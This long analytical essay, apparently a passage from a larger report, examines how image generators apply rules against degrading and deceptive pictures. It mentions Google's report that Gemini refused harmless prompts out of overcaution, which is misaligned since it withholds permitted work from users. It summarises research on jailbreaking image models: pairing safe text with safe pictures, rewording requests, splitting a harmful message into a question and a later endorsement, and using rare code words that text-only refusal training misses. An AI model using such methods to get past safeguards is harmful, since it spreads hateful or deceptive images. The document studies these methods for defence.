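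An illustration of real abuse raises the opposite problem, because it may show a scene that is degrading by any standard without being degrading itself. Suppose a museum wants an image of guards tormenting a prisoner for an exhibition about a prison where nobody was able to take photographs. The caption and the exhibition would focus the picture on the guards' cruelty. A website that admires the guards could publish the same file to mock the prisoner. Midjourney's rules against violence and disturbing content would probably exclude the picture in both cases. Adobe's rule against glorifying graphic violence would distinguish the museum's use from the website's, but only if whoever applied it knew where the picture would appear.

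The developers come closest to agreeing about photographs of real people. Suppose a user uploads a snapshot of a colleague and asks for a realistic picture of him scrubbing a toilet while others film him and laugh. Without his consent, this could count as harassment under OpenAI's policies and would also be a misuse of his likeness. Midjourney's rules for the Editor forbid it too. Even so, a filter would have difficulty recognising the picture as degrading. Sexualised edits, such as those in the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, contain two features a filter can detect, visible nudity and a recognisable face. This picture shows only a man cleaning a toilet in company, and treating that job itself as humiliating would be insulting to everybody who does it for a living.

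### Harmless pictures with harmless words

A picture can demean a group without showing a humiliating scene if the words in it change the scene's meaning. In this table, both pictures and both captions are harmless by themselves.

| | "Time to call pest control" | "Our town welcomes its new immigrants" |
|---|---|---|
| Rats beside a bin | Harmless | Demeaning |
| A family at their front door | Demeaning, if they are recognisably immigrants | Harmless |

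Suppose a filter scores each picture and each caption separately, adds the two scores, and blocks the result if the total is above a threshold t. Let r and f be the scores for the pictures of the rats and the family, and p and w the scores for the pest control and welcome captions. To block both demeaning combinations, the filter needs f + p > t and r + w > t, which add up to r + f + p + w > 2t. To allow both harmless ones, it needs r + p ≤ t and f + w ≤ t, which add up to r + f + p + w ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no set of scores can get all four combinations right. To do that, a filter has to interpret the picture and the words together.

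Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested nine generators for this weakness by requesting pictures with words drawn into them. All nine produced unsafe combinations of pictures and words that were each safe alone. The rate ranged from around 10% to around 70%, and DALL·E 3 was close to the worst. Keyword lists, prompt filters and image filters failed against these combinations, though they might work well on text or pictures alone. The test included other unsafe content besides insults against groups, and it predates the multimodal output filters that OpenAI describes for its 2026 systems. Those filters can read the words and the picture together, but they may still miss the insult.

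### How far people agree

Whatever a filter's design, developers usually train or test it on examples that people have labelled. If people disagree about which pictures are degrading, the filter learns from inconsistent labels. Simply counting how often they agree overstates the consistency, because people who label at random also agree sometimes. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement between several annotators, corrects for this:

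κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is how often two annotators give a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures and all pairs of annotators. C is how often they would agree if they labeled at random, using each label as often as the annotators did overall. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose annotators sort pictures into three classes and use the labels 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Then C is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. With these proportions, a kappa of 0.24 means two annotators agree about 57% of the time, and a kappa of 0.5 means 72%.

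Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, reported kappa for several kinds of generated images. Annotators labeled each image as a weak or absent violation, a borderline case, or an explicit violation.

| Content | Images | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or dehumanising | 100 | 0.24 |
| Suicide | 91 | 0.34 |
| Graphic violence | 130 | 0.37 |
| Self-injury | 112 | 0.38 |
| Nudity | Several sets | 0.46 to 0.57 |

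The hateful and dehumanising images, the category closest to "degrading", produced the least agreement. Even nudity produced only moderate agreement, because some images were borderline. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that an automatic judge seems imprecise in the harder categories partly because the correct answer is uncertain.

The annotators belonged to the research team and had minimal guidance, without detailed criteria or examples. Detailed criteria might well have raised agreement. On the other hand, colleagues at one company probably agree more than members of the public would. The comparison with nudity is rough, since the researchers selected those images differently and kappa depends on the mix of images. A hundred hateful images is a small sample, but the gap is in the expected direction.

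### What 637 raters made of the same pictures

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked a much wider group. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 pairs, each a prompt and the picture a model made from it. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it and five from raters trained in safety policy. The researchers favored pairs on which these verdicts were evenly split, and took unanimous ones only when they ran out of others. In the final set, 450 pairs concern bias (including hate and stereotypes), 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

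The main analysis covers 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found the content and how harmful they thought others would find it.

Inter-rater reliability in Rastogi and colleagues' study was 0.24. This equals the kappa for hateful images in RISE only by coincidence, because they used a different statistic and a finer scale. They also chose pairs that people had already disagreed about, so the figure doesn't measure how much people disagree about generated pictures in general.

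A rater's background made a small difference. A randomly chosen woman has a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score for harm to herself than a randomly chosen man gives for harm to himself, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater is 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest age bands it is 0.503, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. When raters judged how harmful others would find the content, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

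Grouping raters by both age and ethnicity revealed more than grouping them by age alone. The researchers divided agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole and almost 1.4 for young Black raters. The difference is real, but agreement among young Black raters was probably still low. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall figure of 0.24, a ratio of 1.4 puts their agreement with each other at about 0.34.

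Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety test to see whether these differences would change a verdict. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times for each pair. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 bias pairs that the remaining raters passed, about 6% of all bias pairs. Age groups differed little on explicit and violent content.

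Training in a developer's policy seems to change verdicts more. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of these ratings, reports that 25% of the images were called safe by most trained raters but unsafe by the wider group. The two groups disagreed most about bias. With violence, the wider group often did the opposite and passed many images that the trained raters had flagged. The researchers had no information about the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from training. The wider group's verdict also used the higher of each person's two scores, so a rater who thought an image would bother only other people counted as objecting.

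### Why raters objected

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 5,372 comments that the raters also left, which accompany about 17% of the ratings. A third of the raters left none. Since the study uses the same 1,000 pairs and 637 raters as DIVE, it explains the DIVE results but doesn't confirm them independently.

Some comments describe what a rule against degrading images is meant to catch. One rater compared a set of portraits, all of Black men, to photographs from a police line-up. Raters ticked "stereotype" for this item 26 times and "not harmful" 4 times. The insult lies in the choice of faces rather than in any single portrait, so a filter that examined the portraits one by one would miss it.

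Raters also seemed to rank harms, and in their comments nudity tended to outweigh stereotypes and violence. Wang and colleagues suggest that nudity is easier to treat as a yes-or-no matter than stereotypes, which vary by degree. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, raters ticked "sexual" 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. A developer who keeps only the most common label would record a sexual violation and lose the objection that the picture demeans women who work as secretaries.

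Other objections had little to do with degradation. Raters found distorted faces disturbing, and some treated an image that didn't match its prompt as harmful. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify moral concerns in the comments. Comments about purity, a category that includes disgust, and comments about care for others were both associated with higher harm ratings and slightly lower agreement between raters. A filter trained on such ratings could learn to block ugly or badly drawn pictures as harmful.

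Raters also judged the prompt, although they were told to concentrate on the image. They ticked "violent" 28 times for a picture with the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", and several wrote that without the explanation, people would mistake the paint for blood. Others described harmless pictures made from racist prompts. A single label may therefore record an objection to the prompt, the picture or both. An output filter that receives only the picture would be trained on judgements that are partly about the prompt.

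Wang and colleagues tested whether groups rated images differently because people object more to pictures that demean their own group. Women had rated content as more harmful than men did, with a smaller gap between harm to themselves and harm to others. Removing 350 sexual and gender-related pairs barely changed the difference between women and men. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality had just as little effect on the difference between White and non-White raters. The differences therefore don't seem to arise only because people were looking at pictures of their own group.

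### Labels that don't survive a second look

Inconsistent labels can also distort the tests that researchers use to compare filters. I2P, a widely used collection of about 4,700 prompts for testing image generators, came with labels for several kinds of harmful content. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel the prompts. The share labelled as harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1% (from more than 600 prompts to 6), and the share labelled as hate fell from 3.9% to 0.8%. The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant to safety.

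Some of this reflects a different set of categories. The new labels added copyright infringement, which covered 35.1% of the prompts. An innocent prompt can also produce an offensive picture, so a prompt that annotators now consider safe isn't necessarily a bad test of a generator. But a prompt filter is marked wrong if it passes a prompt labelled "harassment", and with I2P's original labels, that decision might have been correct. Jin and colleagues' labels are also open to dispute, since people had to interpret the same abstract categories to produce them.

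### Whether a filter can learn the rule

Some people would conclude that "degrading" has no fixed meaning for a filter to learn. On this view, a developer who trains on the majority verdict teaches the filter the opinions of whichever raters happened to take part. Safety tests often use only a few raters per picture, so replacing one or two can reverse the verdict on a contested case. The filter then applies these chance verdicts as a rule to millions of requests.

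The usual reply is that a word can have clear cases without clear boundaries. DIVE sought out disputed cases, so it can't show that clear ones are rare. On average, more than 15 of the roughly 32 raters per pair still chose the most common of the five possible scores. A developer could also train a filter to predict what share of people would object to a picture. The filter could block pictures that nearly everybody would object to, allow those that hardly anybody would, and send the rest to a stricter check or a person.

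This reply works for pictures whose insult is visible, such as a cartoon that compares an ethnic group to vermin, but not for the picture of the man in the dunce's cap. Raters in these studies couldn't know whether a person in a picture had consented or who would receive it. They might all agree that the man's picture is harmless and still be wrong, because better agreement would make the labels more consistent without supplying those facts.

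Rastogi and colleagues argue that disagreement between raters is informative, and that developers should model groups of raters separately instead of averaging them. Their own attempt to do this had only weak results. They asked a small multimodal model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, to rate the DIVE pairs. They compared its ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.02 when the model had no information about the rater, and 0.23 when it was told to answer as a member of a particular group. Adding examples of that group's ratings made almost no difference. They note that larger models might do better. But even a perfect model of each group's average would leave out the disagreement within the group, which in these data is larger than the differences between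 groups.

A developer who could predict well what each group would object to would still have to decide whose objections count. Blocking whatever any group objects to would stop many pictures that most people consider harmless, while following the majority would mean overruling minorities about insults aimed at them. Letting the depicted group decide seems fair for a cartoon about a religious minority, but it would also let the prime minister's party decide whether anyone may draw her as a baby.

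## "Be truthful" as a rule for images

A rule about truth is hard to apply to a picture because a picture by itself contains no claims. If a picture shows a man in a street, any claim about who he is, when he was there, or whether he was ever there comes from a caption or from viewers, who assume it because the picture looks like a photograph. The rule can look easier to apply than one about degradation, because whether an event took place doesn't depend on whose objections count.

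In February 2026, social media users shared a picture of a grey-bearded man in sunglasses as proof that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in 2019, was alive in Tel Aviv. Tuquero found in *Was Jeffrey Epstein recently spotted in Tel Aviv?* (2026) that the picture had first appeared in a Reddit forum for AI images, and that the original showed the logo of Google's chatbot Gemini. According to AAP's *Purported image of Epstein in Israel is AI-generated*, the person who posted it there acknowledged that it was made with AI. Others then shared a cropped version as evidence. The claim that deceived people was added after the picture was generated, so no output filter could have checked it.

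### Four meanings of the rule

For an image generator, "be truthful" can mean at least four things. Suppose a teacher asks for a realistic picture of the first Moon landing, with two astronauts, a flag and the plaque they left behind.

| Meaning | What the picture is compared with | How this picture could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the request | The user's words | It shows three astronauts |
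| Faithful to the facts | History or science | The flag is Soviet |
| Accurate text and diagrams | Correct words, numbers and labels | The plaque gives the year as 1996 |
| Not deceptive | What viewers will believe about real events | People take it for a newly discovered NASA photograph |

A filter can check fairly easily whether a picture is faithful to the request, because it can have both. Checking the facts or the plaque takes outside knowledge, which a large model may have or be able to look up. The version of the rule against deceiving anybody is the most abstract, because whether a picture deceives depends on people who haven't seen it yet.

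These meanings conflict. A novelist might ask for a picture of cosmonauts planting a Soviet flag on the Moon in 1969. A picture that matched her request would be historically false, so a generator required to be historically accurate would have to refuse or show Americans instead. Applied strictly, the same rule would also forbid pictures of imaginary things such as dragons. OpenAI settles part of this conflict in its addendum on GPT-4o image generation. If a user specifies the demographic attributes of the people in a picture, the company expects the model to comply "even if that means being historically inaccurate".

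Suppose somebody who thinks NASA faked the moon landing asks for a picture of astronauts under studio lights, with a film crew beside them. This picture is also historically false and what the user asked for, but people might believe it. An exemption for fiction doesn't help, since a comedy about the conspiracy theory could need the same picture.

A factually accurate picture can also deceive people. Even if the teacher's picture of the Moon landing were right in every detail, someone could sell it as a lost photograph, and its accuracy would make the fraud more convincing.

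### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" because Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures.

A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Users who asked for people in a particular historical setting,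 or for a white veterinarian, should have got what they asked for.

The aim of showing a range of people applies only when neither the request nor history determines what they look like. A human illustrator would probably understand this without being told. Google's tuning didn't account for it, so it improved pictures of dog walkers but made historical pictures false.

Raghavan gives a separate cause for Gemini's refusals. He says the model became much more cautious over time than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. He does not explain why this happened or trace it to the tuning for diversity. He also gives no figures for how common either fault was.

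A year later, OpenAI reported an automated test for the first of these faults. The test used prompts whose subjects should share certain attributes, such as the founding fathers of the United States, and measured how often the people pictured had them. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o image generation scored 97%. OpenAI says the newer system has saturated the test, meaning that the test can show little further improvement.

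The test leaves out most of what could make a historical picture false. It covers only demographic attributes, so a picture of the founding fathers holding smartphones could get full marks. It excludes prompts in which the user specifies those attributes, because OpenAI wants the model to obey them. The addendum doesn't give the number of prompts or pictures. A gap of five points could easily be chance with 100 pictures per system, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The score also measures agreement with OpenAI's expectations. One of the two example prompts asks for a "stereotypical" Indian person, and a picture can match a stereotype without being true.

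Another test in the same addendum ran open-ended prompts, such as "a doctor", 20 times each. Of the prompts about individuals, 85% produced people of more than one race with GPT-4o, compared with 52% with DALL·E 3. A developer could raise that figure by telling the model to vary everybody's race, but the model would then depict the founding fathers inaccurately, as Gemini did. GPT-4o image generation scored higher on both tests, which suggests that it had become better at recognising when variety was appropriate.

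### Diagrams that are too accurate

The danger with most diagrams is that they might be wrong. A nursing student could learn the wrong anatomy from a picture of the heart with two labels swapped. For a few subjects, however, a correct diagram is more dangerous than a faulty one.

Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make the system produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice create dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A bioweapons expert then assessed the pictures at OpenAI's request and found that, in "limited cases", they were accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI doesn't say how many. It decided to apply the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, and wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images.

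The card for Images 2.5 describes a different test, in which OpenAI gave the image generator biology questions designed for language models and had it write its reasoning and answer inside a picture. OpenAI scored only the answer. Neither version of the generator reached the company's threshold for high biological capability, but it kept the safeguards as a precaution. This doesn't overturn the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because the new test measured whether the model could answer hard questions, not whether its diagrams would help somebody in a laboratory. The newer card reports no expert review of finished diagrams.

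For hazardous subjects, a generator that follows "be truthful" perfectly produces the most dangerous pictures. A developer could train it to draw subtly wrong diagrams instead, but these would deceive honest users, such as a student or a safety officer who might rely on them. Leaving out the hazardous detail or refusing openly avoids deceiving them.

A garbled diagram of a dangerous process may be harmless, so an output filter that blocks only the hazardous ones must distinguish correct diagrams from incorrect ones, which takes expertise. Blocking everything on the topic is simpler, but it also stops diagrams that any textbook might print. OpenAI tested its safety monitor on 772 pictures in this risk category for Images 2.0 and reports that its precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters, without giving either figure.

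### Pictures for false news

Most tests of deception come from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and catalogues false claims. It also sells services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their products spread falsehoods. The company takes claims it has already established to be false, asks a generator to illustrate them, and counts how often the generator produces a picture.

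Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) used this method on Nano Banana Pro in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*. They chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five each about health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. The generator illustrated all 30 on the first attempt. One result was a graph in which measles infections protect against cancer. The generator could render the lettering in such a graph perfectly, and correctly rendered text can make a false claim look more scientific.

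In three cases the generator added believable details that NewsGuard had not requested. For example, it put a real presenter into an invented news broadcast and added the name of a company's chief executive to an invented social media post. The general knowledge that makes unified models useful also makes their fakes more convincing.

Google's general policy forbids misleading activities done "in order to deceive", so the rule depends on the user's intent. When NewsGuard asked about safeguards, Gemini replied that it had guardrails against "knowingly" generating demonstrably false information. A chatbot's account of its own safeguards is weak evidence of what they are, and the 30 pictures suggest that any such guardrail had little effect here.

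NewsGuard's later audits concentrated on politicians. In February 2026, NewsGuard asked three generators for pictures of Epstein with five politicians, including Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', study says* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok Imagine produced all five, while Gemini declined to show Epstein with Trump. According to DW, only ChatGPT refused to make such fakes.

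ChatGPT did much worse in October. Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard asked Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of ten Democratic and ten Republican candidates in the US midterm elections. The system made 16 of the 20, including one of a Senate candidate at a party with Epstein. OpenAI responded that it prohibits using its tools for election interference and acts against users who try it. A possible explanation is that the October candidates were less famous than the February politicians, since a system can more easily protect a president than every candidate for Congress, but the audits don't test this.

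| Generator | Pictures NewsGuard requested | Pictures made |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro, late 2025 | 30 false news claims | 30 |
| Grok Imagine, February 2026 | Epstein with 5 politicians | 5 |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | Epstein with 5 politicians | 0 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, October 2026 | 20 incriminating scenes with candidates | 16 |

These samples are small. Even if the 20 requests in October had been chosen at random, 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The audits also consist entirely of requests that NewsGuard thinks a generator should refuse, so a generator that refused every request for a picture about the news would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a newspaper cartoonist.

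The October figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, where fewer than 2% of attacks in the category that includes compromising pictures of real people produced a visible violation. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, and different judges may explain more. NewsGuard counts a picture of a party as a failure because the party never happened, but an automated grader without that information might mark the picture safe.

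An earlier OpenAI system did better on false news. In a previous audit, NewsGuard sent 20 requests based on false claims to three generators. Grok illustrated 16 of them, Midjourney 9 and OpenAI's DALL·E only 2. OpenAI still banned pictures of public figures then, and in the month before the 2024 US election it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of candidates on the two main parties' tickets (Greene et al., 2025). The end of that ban may explain part of OpenAI's rise from 2 out of 20 to 16 out of 20 in the later audit, though NewsGuard used different requests in the two audits. If so, the blunt rule about names protected people from deception better than the more careful rule that replaced it, although it also blocked harmless pictures of politicians.

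Some false images are easier to block than others. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes an academic study in which OpenAI's image tools blocked all 240 direct requests for compromising scenes of public figures, such as leaders holding extremist symbols, but allowed up to 86% of reworded requests. A filter can check for an extremist symbol, but an image that falsely places someone at a party has no such definite feature to detect.

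Whether a chatbot refuses can also depend on which news organisation it is asked to imitate and whether the request is for text or a picture. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* reports on tests by CORRECTIV, a German newsroom. ChatGPT imitated several German news outlets but blocked similar requests for the BBC and The New York Times. In one case it refused to write a misleading report but still made the accompanying fake picture. Meta AI was the most resistant, producing only one fake media post.

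### Drawing the scene as a cartoon

A generator can sometimes avoid deceiving people without refusing. The 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a form of safe completion for requests for images that show election interference or might discourage voting. ChatGPT now draws these scenes as obvious illustrations. The user can still make a point about stolen ballots, but the image doesn't look like evidence of a real theft.

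This replaces an abstract rule with one that is nearly checkable. A filter can judge whether a picture looks like a photograph more easily than it can predict whether the picture will deceive voters. A Tom's Guide reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and got an illustration (*ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes*, 2026). A second request for realism produced a more polished illustration. This was one journalist's trial of one scene, but Infobae reports that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, also got cartoons when it asked ChatGPT for photographs of election fraud.

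The measure covers scenes of election interference. A candidate at a party with Epstein isn't obviously one, which may be why NewsGuard got realistic pictures from the same company's generator in the same month. A cartoon can also mislead without looking real, for instance by giving the wrong date for the vote. OpenAI says its rules against election interference apply to cartoons too, but a generator can't enforce them just by changing an image's style.

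Other companies don't seem to have made similar progress. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in the autumn and found real safety improvements at only one company.

### Marks of origin

Developers can also let a generator make a realistic picture and attach a mark that records its origin. The novelist can then get her cosmonauts and the teacher can get her Moon landing, without a filter having to classify either of them as honest or dishonest. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark.

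C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, stores a record of a picture's origin as metadata in the image file. The developer adds a short digital fingerprint of the picture to the record and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anybody can use the matching public key to check that the record came from that developer and that nobody has altered it or the picture since. A screenshot, however, creates a new file without the record.

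SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, marks a picture by changing its pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can recognise. OpenAI says SynthID can survive screenshots and other alterations, while metadata can carry more information. The company has added SynthID to the pictures its products generate and is previewing a public website that checks for both SynthID and metadata.

A mark helps only if it stays on the picture and somebody looks for it. Chomnalez and Rubinson found that users could crop off the visible mark on Nano Banana Pro's pictures. Invisible marks survive cropping better, but viewers need a tool to read them. In February 2026, social media users circulated three fake pictures of Epstein with New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as a child. The Standard's *AI manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* reports that Gemini detected SynthID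 when NewsGuard checked them. By then, a post with one of the pictures had more than 1.5 million views, and its author claimed that Grok had called the picture real. NewsGuard counted seven fakes linking politicians to Epstein, with a combined total of more than 21 million views on X, according to Citizen Digital's *AI, manipulated images falsely link some US politicians with Epstein* (2026).

Chatbots could check for people whether an image is AI-generated, but most don't. A California law requires AI-generated images to carry digital labels, but Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for them. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-generated media, even media they had created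 themselves, though they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in text. The British fact-checker Full Fact found that most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real.

The absence of a mark proves very little. The picture may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no marks, or somebody may have removed the mark. People who find no mark may turn to general detection tools, which make mistakes in both directions. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five of them for NewsGuard. Taken together, the tools labelled authentic pictures as AI-generated 13.33% of the time. At that rate, a set of 900 authentic and 100 AI-generated pictures would produce about 120 false positives, more than the number of AI-generated pictures in the set. A politician could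 then cite a false positive to deny an incriminating but real photograph.

Even a perfect mark records only how a picture was made, not whether it is true. The teacher's accurate picture of the Moon landing would carry a mark, while a real photograph of a crowd with the wrong date in its caption would not. Infobae reports that NewsGuard had identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms since February 2026, and that AI-generated pictures supported 23% of them, so most would have spread just as well if every generator had marked every picture. A mark also doesn't make a dangerous biological diagram safer, because the diagram is just as useful to someone who knows a machine drew it.

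## When a model recognises a violation and still does not refuse

A model can fail to refuse even when it has all the information it needs. It may draw a forbidden thing whose appearance it has learned, or produce a message that it recognises as harmful.

Suppose a developer forbids cartoons that compare an ethnic group to vermin. To follow this rule, a model must first represent the concepts in a request, which means connecting the user's words, including any slang, with vermin and with an ethnic group. It must then identify the combination as a violation. Finally, it must act on that result by declining or, in safe completion, by drawing something milder.

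Most safety tests measure only the last of these, by sending a request and checking the output. A failure looks the same whichever ability is missing, but a model that doesn't connect the slang with rats needs different training from one that understands the slang and still draws the cartoon.

### Drawing without describing

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT drew nine famous film posters from memory more accurately than it described them. They had the GPT-5 version draw the posters and, in separate conversations, describe them. They then checked the results against lists of details and found that the pictures were wrong on about 6% of points and the descriptions on 45%. The description of one Harry Potter poster included Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom appears on it.

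The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat because the lists included invented details that the graders had already noticed, and nearly all of these were in the descriptions. Without those entries, one grading run still shows errors on 35% of the points in the descriptions and 5% of those in the pictures.

Aerni and colleagues found the same split in two smaller open-weight models that they trained to draw 600 invented people by name. Given a name, the models drew the right hair and eyes, but they did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about those features. The researchers had trained only the language part of each model, so the knowledge was stored in the same network that answered the questions.

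To see what this means for refusal, the researchers simulated a developer who wants to forbid pictures of feet, a benign stand-in for harmful content. They used Janus-Pro, a unified model that can answer a request with either words or a picture. They first taught it to draw feet in response to an expression so rare that Google found fewer than ten results for it. Then they trained it to refuse, using only text. The training set had 110 requests for feet, each paired with a written refusal, and 110 harmless requests, each paired with an agreement to draw. Some of the forbidden requests contained deliberate misspellings, but none used the rare expression, because the simulated developer doesn't know it exists.

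The researchers ran the whole training three times. On average, the models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. They never refused a harmless request. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. A developer would have got that third model only by luck, and could not have identified it without knowing the expression.

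The models still drew recognisable feet when the researchers forced them to answer with a picture. The training had changed when a model would start a picture, but not what it could draw.

These models could represent feet under the rare name, but their refusals depended mainly on the ordinary word. Perhaps 110 examples taught them only which words to refuse, and a larger, more varied set would have taught them the concept. The setup may also have made the problem worse than it would be in practice. The models had learned the expression only as a label for pictures, whereas people explain real slang in writing, and a model trained on those explanations may connect the slang to the ordinary word. Still, a developer can't list every code word that a closed forum uses, and the experiments with posters and portraits suggest that visual knowledge doesn't reliably carry over into text.

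The experiment also had no output filter, which could have recognised the feet whatever the user called them. Filtering the training data by caption would not have helped in the same way, because explicit pictures whose captions don't mention nudity would stay in, and the model can learn from them.

Better understanding can even make violations more likely. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 15 unified models, includes requests that lead to a violation only if the model combines several pictures or follows a conversation over several turns. Even the two commercial models failed more often on such requests. They evidently understood the material well enough to combine it, but the results don't show whether they missed the violation or recognised it and produced the image anyway.

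### The same message in two parts

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied requests for pictures of signs with harmful claims on them. Each request had three versions. In the direct version, the sign states the claim. In the open version, the sign raises the claim without asserting it. The indirect version adds a separate element that endorses the claim, so the complete sign conveys the same message as in the direct version.

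The requests came from the collection that Liu and colleagues built for their study of harmless pictures with harmless words. Xu and colleagues selected 300 for which OpenAI's gpt-image-2 had returned no picture of the direct version in a trial run. When they sent the requests again, the model returned pictures for 49 of the direct versions (16.3%) and 130 of the indirect ones (43.3%). Because rewording might have weakened the message, an AI judge checked what each picture conveyed. The model returned pictures that endorsed the original claim for 15.3% of the direct versions and 41.3% of the indirect ones.

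The safeguards of gpt-image-2 became more lenient when the sign left the claim open, and mostly stayed lenient when a later edit restored the endorsement. In a series that built each picture through successive edits, the model returned 118 pictures for the open version, only 4 of which endorsed the claim. After the later edit, it returned 102 pictures, 93 of which endorsed the claim.

All 300 requests were chosen because the direct version had failed, which favours the indirect version. On a second attempt, 49 of the direct requests succeeded, so a single refusal can depend on luck. Random samples give a better idea of ordinary behaviour. This table shows how many pictures four generators returned for 100 requests from the same collection and for 100 hateful statements placed on a sign.

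| Generator | Sign requests, direct | Sign requests, indirect | Hateful statements, direct | Hateful statements, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 78 | 91 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 98 | 99 | 19 | 29 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 95 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 95 | 96 | 53 | 81 |

The indirect version did at least as well everywhere, but some gaps are small. The difference of 5 pictures for gpt-image-2 on hateful statements could be chance, while Ideogram's difference of 28 almost certainly isn't. Seedream blocked hardly anything in either form, so indirect wording could make little difference.

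It is reasonable to treat an open question more leniently than an assertion, because someone who raises a claim may want to rebut it, but it is a mistake to ignore the rest of the sign. The researchers could observe only what gpt-image-2 returned, so these results can't show whether it understood the complete message or which of its safeguards determined the outcome.

### Restoring a refusal from inside

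Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open-weight model whose internal states they could read and change. They gave it text-only messages. Across 108 matching sets, it refused 29.6% of the direct versions, 8.3% of the open ones and 19.4% of the indirect ones. They report that the model recognised the indirect version as endorsing the claim and as harmful, yet often didn't refuse it.

In 13 of the sets, the model refused the direct version but neither of the others. Its answers to all 13 indirect versions preserved and endorsed the original claim, so it had understood the meaning. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the model to stop it refusing.

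A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. To find what researchers call a refusal direction, they compare average activations:

r = average for refused requests − average for answered requests

The further a new request's activations lie along r, the closer the model usually is to refusing. Leaving the claim open lowered this reading in 99 of 105 further sets. Endorsing the claim again recovered 63% of the drop on average, so the model's tendency to refuse returned only partly even though the original meaning was fully restored.

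This pattern is only a correlation, since the reading might accompany refusal without causing it. Xu and colleagues tested for cause by changing the activations while leaving the message alone. They took the activations z at layer 52 of 64, over the last 21 tokens of the prompt, and calculated

m = z(direct version) − z(indirect version)

Then they ran the indirect version again, adding m at that layer and letting the remaining layers run as usual. The model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. The words were the same as before, so the change in activations must have caused the refusals.

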